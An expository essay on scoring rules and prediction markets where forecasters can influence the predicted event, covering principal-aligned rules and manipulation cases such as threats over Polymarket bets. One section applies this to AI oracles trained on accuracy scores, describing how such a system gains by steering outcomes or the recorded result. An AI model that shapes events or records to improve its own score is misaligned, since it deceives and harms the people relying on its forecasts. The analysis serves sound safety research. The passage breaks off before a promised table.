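# The cost of removing a forecaster's incentive to influence what it predicts

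## How scoring rules pay for honest forecasts

A firm pays an employee to forecast whether a new product will ship on time, and the more accurate her forecast, the more she earns. But she also works on the product, so she could forecast a late launch and then let a deadline slip. The example comes from research on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes a study by the computer scientists Shi, Conitzer and Guo of markets whose participants could influence the event they were betting on.

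What must the firm give up, in money or otherwise, to get an honest forecast without giving the employee a reason to cause the delay? How does that loss grow with her power over the launch and with the number of colleagues who forecast alongside her? The answers matter for whether people could use an advanced AI system only to answer questions, since its developers would probably train it on how accurate its answers turn out to be.

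The standard way to pay for a forecast is with a scoring rule, a formula fixed in advance that sets the payment from the forecaster's reported probabilities and the outcome. People have long used such rules in weather and economic forecasting, student testing and risk analysis, according to Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003).

The principal is the person or body that asks for the forecast, pays for it and cares about the outcome. The report r is a list of probabilities, with rᵢ for outcome i, and S(r, i) is the payment when outcome i happens. A forecaster whose true beliefs are p expects to receive S(r, p) = Σ pᵢ S(r, i), the average of the possible payments weighted by her probabilities. The scoring rule S is proper if no report gives her a higher expected payment than r = p, and strictly proper if every other report gives her less. This all assumes that she is indifferent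 to risk and cares only about her payment.

A scoring rule can sound fair and still be improper. Suppose the firm pays $1,000 times the probability the employee gave to the outcome that happened. She believes the product has a 70% chance of shipping on time. If she reports 70%, she expects 0.7 × $700 + 0.3 × $300 = $580. If she claims to be certain of an on-time launch, she expects 0.7 × $1,000 = $700, so she will claim certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss this linear score as intuitively appealing but improper.

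### Two proper rules and one forecast

The two best-known proper rules are nearly as old as the subject. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the quadratic rule in 1950:

S(r, i) = 2rᵢ − Σⱼ rⱼ²

The statistician I. J. Good followed in 1952 with the logarithmic rule:

S(r, i) = ln rᵢ

Below are the payments under each for the employee who believes in a 70% chance of an on-time launch, in thousands of dollars.

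| Reported chance of on time | Quadratic: on time | Quadratic: late | Quadratic: expected | Logarithmic: on time | Logarithmic: late | Logarithmic: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | **0.58** | −0.36 | −1.20 | **−0.61** |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

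The honest report earns the highest expected payment in both cases. Under the quadratic rule, the expected payment S(r, p) equals Σ pⱼ² − Σ (pⱼ − rⱼ)². The forecaster controls only the second sum, the squared distance between her report and her belief, so telling the truth maximizes her expected payment whatever she believes. Shading the forecast by 20 points in either direction costs her $80 on average. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/rⱼ), which depends on the direction of the shading. Exaggerating to 90% costs her about $154, while retreating to 50% costs about $82. If she declares an outcome impossible and it happens, she owes an infinite sum, which no principal could collect.

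The negative numbers are not a problem in themselves. Hanson writes both rules with a multiplier b, which sets the size of the payments, and an amount aᵢ, which the principal adds when outcome i occurs and which can differ between outcomes. The expected value of these added amounts, Σ pᵢaᵢ, doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports, so they don't change her best report. The firm could add a $500 bonus for an on-time launch to the quadratic rule, and she would still report 70%.

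### The convex curve behind every proper rule

The quadratic and logarithmic rules belong to a large family of proper scoring rules, all described by a single theorem. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy characterised the proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Hendrickson and Buehler extended the result to a class of continuous quantities in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later gave a complete version and made Leonard Savage's 1971 form of the theorem rigorous.

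A graph can show the forecaster's expected payment on the vertical axis against her true probability p of an on-time launch on the horizontal axis. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 70% pays 0.02 if the product is late and 0.82 if it is on time. Her expected payment for that report is the average of the two, weighted by 1 − p and p, so it forms a straight line from 0.02 at the left edge to 0.82 at the right. Every possible report has its own line. A forecaster who believes p maximizes her expected payment by choosing the report whose line is highest at p. Together, these highest points form a curve that sags in the middle. The curve is convex, meaning that it never bulges upward, because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines.

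This curve is the expected-score function G, where G(p) is the expected payment of a forecaster who believes p and reports it. If the rule is proper, the line belonging to report r touches the curve at r. The theorem puts this in a formula:

S(r, p) = G(r) + g(r)·(p − r)

Here g(r) is a subgradient of G at r, meaning the slope of a line that touches the curve at r and never rises above it. Where the curve is smooth, the only such slope is the ordinary derivative. At a corner there are several, and the principal may pick any of them. With more than two outcomes, the same idea applies with planes instead of lines, and the dot stands for an inner product.

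For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to 0.5 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.7, the curve has a height of 0.58 and a slope of 0.8. The tangent there rises by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to reach 0.82 at p = 1, and falls by 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to reach 0.02 at p = 0. These two heights are the payments in the table. The tangent at 0.9 has a height of 0.50 at p = 0.7, which is 0.08 below the curve. This gap is how much a forecaster who believes 0.7 loses on average by reporting 0.9.

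*Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) proves both directions on one slide. If a rule pays along the tangents of a convex function G, then S(r, p) ≤ G(p), because a tangent never rises above the curve, and the forecaster reaches G(p) by reporting p. Conversely, for any proper rule, the best achievable payment is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, so it is convex, and the line for each honest report touches it. A principal who wants a proper rule therefore chooses only the shape of G and the slope at any corners.

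A scoring rule is strictly proper only if its curve, G, has no straight stretches. A rule that pays $1,000 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, and nothing otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. Its G is V-shaped, equal to $1,000 times the larger of p and 1 − p. Reports of 60% and 90% lie on the same arm of the V and earn the same, so a forecaster who believes 90% loses nothing by reporting 60%. The principal therefore learns only which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely.

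Wang and Yu show that every decision problem yields a proper scoring rule. The principal takes the action that is best given the forecast and pays the forecaster whatever that action turns out to be worth. In their example, a traveller chooses between walking, which is worth 10 in clear weather and 2 in snow, and riding, which is worth 4 either way. If p is the chance of snow, the expected payment for an honest forecast, G, is the larger of 4 and 10 − 8p. G has a corner at p = 75%, where the traveller should switch from walking to riding.

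The sag in the curve also rewards the employee for gathering information. Suppose she could phone a supplier before forecasting, and expects the call to move her belief to either 95% or 45%, with equal chances. Her average belief would still be 70%, but the average of G at the two new beliefs is 0.705, compared with 0.58 at the old one. Under the quadratic rule, the call is therefore worth $125 to her, and she will make it if it costs her less than that. If the curve were flatter, the call would be worth less to her.

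In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) wrote that his 1956 paper had two aims: to pay a weatherman so that he would state his actual probabilities, and to pay him so that he would perform the experiments his client would have performed at the same cost. The solution for the second aim amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business and making a fair side bet with him on the weather.

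### Paying several forecasters for the price of one

A firm with one informed employee usually has others. If it pays each of them by a proper scoring rule, it pays repeatedly for the same knowledge. Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* gives the example of agents who all hold identical information. Each collects a full reward, although only the first has added anything.

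Robin Hanson's remedy is the market scoring rule. The principal posts a starting forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast, and is paid the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Nobody can change the old forecast's score, so each participant does best by maximising the score of her own forecast, which under a proper rule means reporting what she believes. Suppose the firm has three employees, starts at 50%, and uses the quadratic rule scaled to $1,000.

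| Forecaster | Change in forecast | Receives if on time | Receives if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% to 70% | $320 | −$480 |
| Second | 70% to 60% | −$140 | $260 |
| Third | 60% to 90% | $300 | −$900 |
| Total | 50% to 90% | $480 | −$1,120 |

The totals depend only on the first and last forecasts. If r₀ is the starting forecast and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the three that follow, the principal pays [S(r₁) − S(r₀)] + [S(r₂) − S(r₁)] + [S(r₃) − S(r₂)]. S(r₁) and S(r₂) cancel, which leaves S(r₃) − S(r₀). This is called a telescoping sum. If the firm had paid each employee separately for improving on the starting forecast, an on-time launch would have cost it $980 instead of $480.

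In effect, each new participant pays off the previous one, and the principal settles only with the last. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, concludes that any number of people can revise the forecast any number of times at no additional cost. The principal pays the most when the participants end up certain of the truth. If the forecast starts at 50%, that costs at most $500 under the quadratic rule. For the logarithmic rule, Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the bound as b ln m when the m outcomes start out equally likely, which is $693 for two outcomes and b = $1,000.

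Since participants can lose money, each must show that she can cover her worst loss; the third employee above would have to deposit $900. The guarantee of honesty also applies only to someone who forecasts once. A participant who expects another turn may push the forecast the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting it. Conitzer describes this manoeuvre, as do Chen and Pennock.

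### The assumption that nobody can influence the event

So far we have treated p as a fact about the world that the forecaster observes. The employee compares S(0.7, p) with S(0.9, p) at the same p, and the theorem holds because changing her forecast moves her to a different line on the graph without changing her position along the bottom. McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this as the fourth of McCarthy's assumptions and notes that most later work on scoring rules assumes the same.

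At the firm, both halves of the assumption can fail. The employee can hold up the launch. If she can guarantee a delay and forecasts it with certainty, she collects $1,000, compared with the $580 she expects from an honest 70%. Her report would still be honest, because propriety gives her a reason to report the odds truthfully but doesn't restrict her from changing them. The managers can also respond to a gloomy forecast by sending more engineers, which changes the odds it described. Then p depends on r, and comparing reports at a fixed p no longer describes her choice.

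### An AI system in the forecaster's position

In AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that people use only to answer questions or make forecasts. It does not control robots or trading accounts, and people decide whether to act on its answers.

Developers can train such a system with the same formulas that a firm would use to pay an employee. The system outputs probabilities r, the records show that outcome i occurred, and training adjusts the system's internal parameters to raise the average of S(r, i) over many such cases. Statisticians fit ordinary models this way too. Gneiting and Raftery recommend choosing a strictly proper rule and maximising the mean score over the data. They point out that maximum likelihood, the most familiar method of statistical estimation, is the special case that uses the logarithmic rule. Language models learn to predict the next fragment of a text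 by maximising that same score.

In training, the score takes the place of the payment, because training favours parameters that produce high scores. McCarthy's assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome holds for old data, since the launch dates in the records are already settled. It may not hold when developers score the system on forecasts that people read before the outcome is known. A forecast about next quarter's launch can reach the managers who decide how many engineers to assign to it, and the score then depends partly on what they do.

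## Why a paid forecaster gains from changing the outcome

If an employee is paid under the quadratic rule scaled to $1,000 and can guarantee a late launch, she earns $420 more by causing the delay and forecasting it than she expects to earn from an honest forecast of 70%.

In general, a forecaster's stake is the change in her expected payment when the probabilities of the outcomes change. If she believes p and reports it, she expects G(p), the height of the convex curve at p. If she can move the true probability to p′ and then report p′, she expects G(p′). Moving it is therefore worth

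G(p′) − G(p)

before she subtracts whatever the action costs her.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. If the forecaster raises that chance to 90%, its expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.82 under the quadratic rule, and from −0.69 to −0.33 under the logarithmic rule. Both rules are symmetric, so lowering the chance to 10% raises the score by the same amount, and the forecaster gains from making either outcome more certain.

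How much the employee can gain also depends on the initial chance of an on-time launch. This is what she can expect to be paid if she moves that chance away from 70% and reports the new figure.

| New chance of on time | Expected payment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | +$420 |
| 80% | $680 | +$100 |
| 70% | $580 | 0 |
| 50% | $500 | −$80 |
| 30% | $580 | 0 |
| 10% | $820 | +$240 |
| 0% | $1,000 | +$420 |

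If the forecaster has only a little influence, she does best by making an on-time launch more likely. Delaying the launch raises her expected pay only if she can push the chance of an on-time launch below 30%. If she fully controls the outcome, she earns the same whether the launch is on time or late, but making it late usually takes less work.

All this assumes that she decides what to do before she reports. If she has already reported 70%, she receives $820 for an on-time launch and $20 for a late one, so she earns $800 more by getting the product out on time. A forecaster who plans ahead will report the outcome she intends to bring about.

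### How a market changes the stake

Hanson's market scoring rule pays only for the change from the previous forecast r, so an honest participant expects to earn the gap between the curve and its tangent at r. Wang and Yu give this gap as 2(p′ − r)² for the quadratic rule.

If an employee's colleagues have left the forecast for an on-time launch at 70%, she collects $180 by guaranteeing that the launch is on time and $980 by guaranteeing that it is late. A lone forecaster earns the same from guaranteeing either outcome, but the market pays far more for bringing about the one the previous forecaster thought unlikely.

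Even honest participants can have a financial interest in the wrong outcome. One of the three employees in the earlier example lowered the forecast from 70% to 60%. She still thought an on-time launch was more likely than not, but she receives $260 if the product is late and loses $140 if it is on time, so she is $400 better off with a delay.

### Why no strictly proper rule has a zero stake

Under a strictly proper rule, the firm cannot choose a curve that gives the employee no stake. Such a curve would need G(p′) = G(p) for every pair of probabilities, which would make it a flat line, but the curve of a strictly proper rule is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches.

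A flat curve corresponds to a flat fee. Its tangent is the curve itself, so the employee earns the same amount whatever she reports and whatever happens. She has no reason to delay the launch, but she also has no reason to think about her forecast. If the curve is flat only between 40% and 60%, she gains nothing within that range by moving the probability or by reporting it accurately.

For any uncertain event, the curve also lies below the straight line that joins its two ends:

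G(p) < (1 − p)·G(0) + p·G(1)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of G(0) and G(1), so at least one of them exceeds G(p). Under every strictly proper rule, then, an uncertain forecaster would gain by making at least one of the outcomes certain. The firm can influence which one, because a bonus for an on-time launch tilts the graph of G without changing its curvature. Principal-aligned scoring rules use this freedom.

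### Research and interference earn the same reward

The employee's expected score is higher when she is nearly sure of the outcome than when she is uncertain, so she can gain either by doing research or by influencing the outcome. Suppose she believes an event has a 50% chance of happening and could run a test that would move her belief to 90% or 10%, with equal chances. Under the quadratic rule, her expected score is 0.50 at a belief of 50% and 0.82 at either 90% or 10%, so the test is worth 0.32. She would gain the same 0.32 by forcing the probability to 90%.

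With other curves and other tests the two amounts can differ, but bringing about the test result with the highest G is always worth at least as much as running the test. This is because the test's value is the average of G over its possible results, minus G(p), and an average cannot exceed its largest member. In the earlier example, the phone call to the supplier was worth $125 to the employee, while raising the actual chance to 95%, the more favourable of the call's two possible results, would be worth $325.

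Paying less is of limited use to the firm, because multiplying every payment by b multiplies both the reward for the test and the reward for interfering by b. Each is worth $320 at b = $1,000 and $32 at b = $100.

Suppose the test costs the employee $50 in time, and interference costs her $200 in effort and risk of dismissal. Any b between about $156 and $625 will lead her to run the test and leave the launch alone. If interference costs her only $40, no b will do this, because any payment large enough to make the test worthwhile also makes interference profitable.

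### Three meanings of capability

A forecaster who cares only about her payment will interfere when

b × [G(p′) − G(p)] > the cost to her of moving the probability from p to p′

When people call a forecaster "more capable", they may mean any of three parts of this inequality: how far she can move the probabilities, how little it costs her to move them, or how much she knows, which determines how uncertain she is to begin with.

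Starting from 50%, the forecaster's gain under the quadratic rule grows with the square of how far she can move the probability. Moving it by 10 points is worth $20, by 20 points $80, and by 40 points $320. Halving the cost of interference has the same effect on her decision as doubling her pay.

Knowledge alone reduces a forecaster's gain from influencing the outcome. If she already believes an outcome is 95% likely, she expects $905, so making it certain would add only $95. But someone who understands a project well enough to forecast it may also know which supplier to call to delay it, so in practice knowledge can give her more ways to influence the outcome and make doing so easier.

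The remedies for interference depend on different parts of the inequality. Principal-aligned payments are meant to work even if a forecaster has unlimited reach and loses nothing by interfering. Giving an adviser a share in the result means she loses more if she interferes harmfully. Randomised decisions and unread answers address only the reach a forecaster has through its report. Competition between predictors depends on knowledge, because a rival can exploit a distorted forecast only if it knows enough to make a better one.

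*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) studies the role of cost. In its model, two employees choose each week whether to work hard on a shared project, and more weeks of hard work make success more likely. They also trade on the project's success in a market that uses the quadratic rule.

If employees prefer working hard or slacking off for reasons apart from the market's payouts, and the strength of that preference is within a certain range, both work as they would have without the market and forecast truthfully. If they are otherwise indifferent between the two, they may slack off and misreport. Even when the market doesn't change their behavior, the project can still suffer, because employees who prefer slacking off do so with or without the market.

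### When colleagues bet on both sides

With several forecasters, some may gain from success and others from failure. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, ask whether the forecasters' efforts to change the outcome cancel out. They model a market inside a firm where traders bet on whether a project will meet its deadline. The traders start with different opinions, so optimists bet on success and pessimists bet against it. Each trader can also work to change the project's odds, and each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.

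Every trader pushes the project towards the outcome she has bet on. She stops when the cost of a little more effort reaches the size of

(π − p)/A

Here π is the trader's own probability of success, p is the market price and A measures her aversion to risk. Traders who disagree strongly with the market or tolerate more risk hold larger positions, so they manipulate more.

Suppose two traders are equally cautious, but one ends up believing the chance of success is 50% and the other 10%. In the model, the price is then 25%. The optimist is 25 points away from the price and the pessimist only 15, so the optimist works harder to bring about success than the pessimist does to prevent it, and together they raise the chance of success. If the price is above 50%, the pessimist works harder. Together they always push the price towards 50%, but never past it.

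Employees who bet on opposite sides of a market about their firm's project restrain each other, whereas a lone forecaster would want to push the probability all the way to 0 or 1. But the employees' opposing efforts waste work, as when one stays late to make up for a delay that another caused. Opening the market also changes the project's chances, so the market no longer just measures them.

The model makes some strong simplifications. Traders take the price as given, and their wealth doesn't affect their willingness to take risks. Ottaviani and Sørensen left others to measure how much manipulation takes place in real firms.

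### The 2003 dispute over terrorism futures

The best-known argument about this problem concerned the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, that never opened. According to Science News, participants would have bet on topics such as Syria's gross domestic product and political instability in Iran. But the developers' website invited suggestions for other topics and mentioned terrorist attacks and assassinations as possibilities. In July 2003 critics denounced the project as a "terrorism futures market", and the Pentagon cancelled it the same week.

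Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan had warned that terrorists could profit from an attack they were planning, or place false bets to mislead the intelligence services. Hanson, one of the project's designers, answered such objections in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). He accepted that sabotage for profit was possible in principle but found no case of anyone using financial markets to profit from it. The official investigation of the September 11 attacks had found no suspicious trades.

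The closest case he found was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. In 2002 Duronio spent $20,000 on options that would pay if the company's share price fell, and planted destructive code in a thousand of its computers. The code caused $3 million in damage, but the share price did not fall and the authorities soon caught him.

Hanson's explanation is that sabotage takes both money and access, and people who have one seldom have the other, so the two groups would have to find each other in secret. Prices also move for many other reasons, so saboteurs would need to act many times to be fairly confident of a profit, and a person well placed for one act is rarely well placed for a series. Prediction markets also usually involve much less money than stock markets. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running academic exchange for betting on elections, accepted between $5 and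 $500 from each trader.

Hanson allowed for exceptions. People have murdered for life insurance, where one person can acquire a large stake in an event and cause it directly. In *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he adds the case of a trader who bet against a European company in 2010 and poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived and the police caught the trader. Hanson concludes that prediction markets face a substantial risk only when the events they cover are far easier to influence than a company's share price.

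### Two cases from 2026

Betting on prediction markets has grown a great deal since Hanson wrote his chapter, and some bets depend on events that one person can influence. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh. Bettors on Polymarket, a large prediction market, had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The contract didn't count intercepted missiles, so those who had bet against a strike would win if what fell was only debris from an interception.

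In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me*, Fabian (2026) writes that strangers then pressed him to change his report, and that someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings if he could persuade Fabian to change it. One man sent death threats, writing that Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that the Washington Post had reviewed one of the threatening messages.

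Fabian did not change his report and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities. According to Parameter (2026), members of Congress have proposed a "Death Bets Act" to prohibit markets on war and political violence.

The bettors could have gained a great deal, and sending a message took almost no effort, though it risked prosecution. They failed because they could not change the report themselves, and the only person able to change it refused. Fabian points out that a less scrupulous journalist might have given way.

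French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor and then profited from weather contracts, according to *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

The bettors wanted a different news report, and the suspected French trader wanted a different temperature reading, so none of them had to change the event itself. Scoring rules have the same weakness, because they pay according to the recorded outcome. An employee who keeps the log of launch dates could collect her $1,000 by entering a false date, without delaying the product.

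Many of the other recent scandals involve bettors who allegedly used inside knowledge, rather than bettors who influenced the outcome. A US soldier faces charges of using classified information to bet on the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, turning $33,000 into more than $400,000, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*. In Israel, prosecutors have indicted a reservist and a civilian for betting on secret plans before the war with Iran in June 2025.

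### Limits on who may bet, and how much

The distinction between knowledge and influence matters for regulation because a market needs informed traders for accurate prices. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) separates the "informational risk" that traders will misuse confidential information from the "structural risk" that they can influence the event. The main US anti-fraud rule for prediction-market contracts prohibits deception but does not generally require traders to disclose what they know. A trader who knows more than others therefore does not break the law merely by trading, unless the information was obtained or used deceptively in breach of a duty.

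Some proposals would exclude whole groups of people or types of contract. According to Fortune (2026), one bill would bar US government employees from trading on prediction markets. InGame, a trade publication, describes a proposal to remove contracts whose outcome a trader can help determine, such as a pitcher's bet on whether his next pitch will be a ball. Inside a firm, excluding the people who can delay the launch would often exclude those who know most about it.

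Hanson's chapter in Hahn and Tetlock suggests limiting each person's position instead. Suppose an on-time launch is worth $200 to an employee's professional reputation, and the firm judges that a $100 interest in success is enough to keep her from doing harm. It can then let her pay $50 for a bet that returns $100 if the project is late. If the launch is on time, she gains $200 in reputation and loses the $50 she paid, for a net gain of $150. If it is late, she makes $50 on the bet, so she is still $100 better off with an on-time launch.

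The firm has to estimate both figures and stop her from betting through a friend. The limit also restricts how much she can earn from bad news. If she is convinced the project will be late, she may reach her limit before the price reflects what she knows.

Some employees gain nothing from an on-time launch, so any bet on a delay would give them a reason to cause one. Hanson suggests that the firm give them a bonus for timely completion and let them trade it away until they have no financial stake in whether the launch is on time. The firm would then be paying so that these employees could bet on a delay without gaining from one, and it would owe the bonus to every such employee whose forecast it wanted.

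## Principal-aligned scoring rules and the cost of adding forecasters

A firm can also build a bonus for an on-time launch into the scoring rule and make it so large that the forecaster never gains from a delay. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) work out which scoring rules have this property and how having many forecasters affects the total payment. They call a rule principal-aligned if a forecaster can never earn more by doing something that lowers the principal's expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes to the principal, weighted by their probabilities.

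In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes their model as one in which the experts report first and can then act to change the probabilities. The experts care only about the payment. At the firm, the employee hands in her forecast and then decides whether to let a deadline slip. She takes no pride in a successful launch and faces no other penalty for spoiling it, so only the payment can deter her.

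### One forecaster and two outcomes

After the employee reports r, her pay depends only on whether the product ships on time. The two possible payments are the heights of the tangent at the two edges of the graph. She therefore earns G′(r), the tangent's slope, more if the launch is on time than if it is late, as the formulas in *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (Cai, Mahdian and colleagues, 2013) show. Where the slope is negative, she profits from a delay. So with two outcomes, a proper rule is principal-aligned if its curve never falls as the chance of an on-time launch rises. The condition is the same if she makes her plans before she reports, because she then compares the height of the curve at different probabilities.

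The ordinary quadratic rule fails this test. Its curve falls between 0% and 50%, and it is steepest at 0%, where an employee earns $2,000 more from a late launch than from an on-time one. The smallest bonus that removes every negative slope is therefore $2,000 for an on-time launch. The firm can then subtract $1,000 whatever happens, which leaves, in thousands of dollars,

G(p) = 2p²

The table gives the payments under this rule, and the last column shows an employee's expected payment if she believes the launch has a 70% chance of being on time.

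| Reported chance of on time | Paid if on time | Paid if late | Expected at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | $1,500 | −$500 | $900 |
| 70% | $1,820 | −$980 | **$980** |
| 90% | $1,980 | −$1,620 | $900 |
| 100% | $2,000 | −$2,000 | $800 |

The bonus doesn't change her rewards for accuracy, so reporting a forecast 20 points away from what she believes still costs her $80 on average, and the phone call to the supplier is still worth $125 to her.

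But the bonus does change what the firm pays. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, an honest forecaster always expects at least $500, which the firm could deduct in advance. Her expected payment would then range from zero if she thinks the odds are even to $500 if she is certain either way. Under the aligned rule, it ranges from zero if she is certain of a late launch to $2,000 if she is certain of an on-time one. The highest expected payment is four times as large, though the reward for accuracy is the same.

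No other aligned rule that penalizes misreporting this heavily at every belief costs less. The curve's slope must start at zero or above, and the curvature of the quadratic rule adds $4,000 to the slope between 0% and 100%, so the curve rises by at least $2,000.

An employee who knows that the launch will be late earns nothing by saying so. She still prefers to tell the truth, because a report of 50% would cost her $500, but she would do just as well by not forecasting. If the firm wants her to forecast, it has to add a fee for taking part, and it has to pay that fee to forecasters with good news as well, because a fee paid only for bad news would reward delays again.

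The bonus needed to align the forecaster doesn't depend on how much power she has. If she can move the probability by one point at no cost to herself, any negative slope gives her a reason to do it, so the firm must pay the full $2,000. The same bonus is enough if she can fully determine the outcome. The rule is therefore better value the more power the forecaster has.

### Three outcomes and a loss of detail

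The aligned rule also gives the employee a large interest in an on-time launch. After reporting 70%, she earns $2,800 more if the product ships on time. She might skip the final tests to meet the date, and the firm could get a faulty product that it values less than a late one. To prevent this, the firm has to count a faulty launch as a separate outcome.

Suppose a sound launch on time is worth $100,000 to the firm, a late launch $60,000 and a faulty launch nothing. The firm pays the employee $1,000 for a sound launch on time and nothing for a faulty one. What should it pay for a late one?

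Suppose the firm pays her $800 for a late launch. If she thinks a product launched on schedule has a 65% chance of being sound, the firm should launch on schedule, since doing so is worth $65,000 to it on average. But she would earn only $650 on average from that launch, so she prefers to cause a delay. If the firm instead pays $400 for a late launch, she will rush the product out even when the chance that it is sound is only 55%. She expects to earn $550 by doing so, although the firm would prefer a delay to a launch worth $55,000 on average.

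Only a payment of $600 removes both temptations. The same argument applies to any list of outcomes when the forecaster's actions are unrestricted. For a given report, her pay must be a constant plus a fixed, non-negative share of the principal's utility:

S(r, i) = a(r) + b(r)·uᵢ, with b(r) ≥ 0

Here uᵢ is what outcome i is worth to the principal. The firm rewards accuracy by letting a and b vary with the report. But the employee's expected pay then depends on her beliefs only through the firm's expected utility. Suppose a certain delay is worth $60,000 to the firm, and so is a gamble with a 60% chance of a sound launch and a 40% chance of a faulty one. An employee who believes one of these loses nothing by reporting the other. The firm learns what the project is worth on average, but it can't pay her to reveal which of the two she expects. With two outcomes, the expected utility determines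 the probability, so this problem doesn't arise.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a similar limit applies to an adviser who recommends an action. Boeken and colleagues offer a way around this limit when the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by at least some amount Δ. The principal can then add a small score for accuracy, capped so that it never outweighs a difference of Δ. The same method would work at the firm if the employee could do harm only in large amounts. It fails if she can do a little harm at a time, because she will lose less from some small harms than she gains from the extra accuracy.

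Shi and colleagues extend their model to forecasters whose actions are restricted and to principals whose utility is uncertain. In both cases, they find a wider range of aligned rules. The three launches can illustrate why.

Suppose first that the employee's actions are restricted so that she can only make things worse. She can turn a sound launch into a late one or a late launch into a faulty one, but she cannot gamble. The firm's payments then have to follow its ranking of the outcomes but need not be proportional to their value. The firm can add bonuses of $4,000 for a sound launch and $2,000 for a late one to the three-outcome quadratic rule, and it will get a forecast of all three probabilities. After the firm deducts what it safely can, the highest expected payment is $4,000, compared with $667 without the bonuses.

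When the firm is uncertain of its utility, the payments it can offer depend on how much protection it wants. Suppose it knows only that a late launch is worth between 60% and 90% as much as a sound one. If it insists that the forecaster must never profit from an action that would hurt it at any value in that range, it can pay only a flat fee. Some choices between delaying and gambling hurt the firm at one end of the range and help it at the other, so she must be indifferent to all of them. If the firm wants only to stop her from profiting from actions that would hurt it at every value in the range, it can set the payment for a late launch anywhere from 60% to 90% of the way between the other two payments, and vary it within that band according to what she reports.

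### Why ten forecasters cost ten times as much

An ordinary market scoring rule keeps the firm's bill the same however many forecasters take part, because each one in effect pays off the one before. Adding the $2,000 bonus to this rule doesn't work. The firm pays the new score minus the old one, and both include the bonus, so it cancels.

The firm would have to pay each employee the bonus on top of what the market pays. If the current forecast is 100% and an employee lowers it to 0%, she earns $4,000 more from a late launch than from an on-time one, so she needs a $4,000 bonus. The firm can recover $2,000 of this through a fixed deduction and still leave her with an expected payment of at least zero, whatever she believes. Her expected payment is then 2p² again, the same as if she had forecast alone, so the firm loses all the savings from the market.

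Shi and colleagues prove that no principal-aligned mechanism avoids this. Roughly, with n forecasters, any such mechanism must in the worst case cost the principal Θ(n) times as much as one that isn't aligned, meaning that the ratio grows in proportion to n, up to constant factors.

A fair comparison needs a measure of how strongly a mechanism rewards accuracy, since a firm could always save money by rewarding it less. Shi, Conitzer and Guo's erratum (2009) gives the corrected definition. A proper scoring rule provides incentive c if a forecaster can't get within c of the best expected payment by always filing the same dummy report. More exactly, for every dummy report r there must be some belief p at which

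G(p) − S(r, p) ≥ c

When there are several forecasters, this has to hold for each of them whatever the others report. Under the quadratic rule, the safest dummy report is 50%. A forecaster who files it loses up to $500 compared with an honest one, and loses the full $500 when she is certain of the outcome. The quadratic rule and its aligned version therefore both provide an incentive of $500.

An aligned rule must pay each forecaster at least c when everyone is rightly certain of an on-time launch. This assumes that an honest employee must never expect to lose money, whatever she believes, since otherwise she would refuse to take part.

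An employee who always reports 0% is being honest if the launch is sure to be late, so her expected pay in that case is at least zero. An aligned rule never pays her less for an on-time launch than for a late one, so the same report earns at least zero however likely an on-time launch is. By the definition of incentive c, honesty earns at least c more than always reporting 0% at some belief, so the curve's height there is at least c. The curve never falls as the chance of an on-time launch rises, so its height is also at least c at 100%.

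The argument applies to each employee separately, with the others' reports held fixed, so with n employees the total is at least nc. The next table compares the mechanisms at c = $500 when the market starts at 50% and all the employees are certain, correctly, that the launch will be on time.

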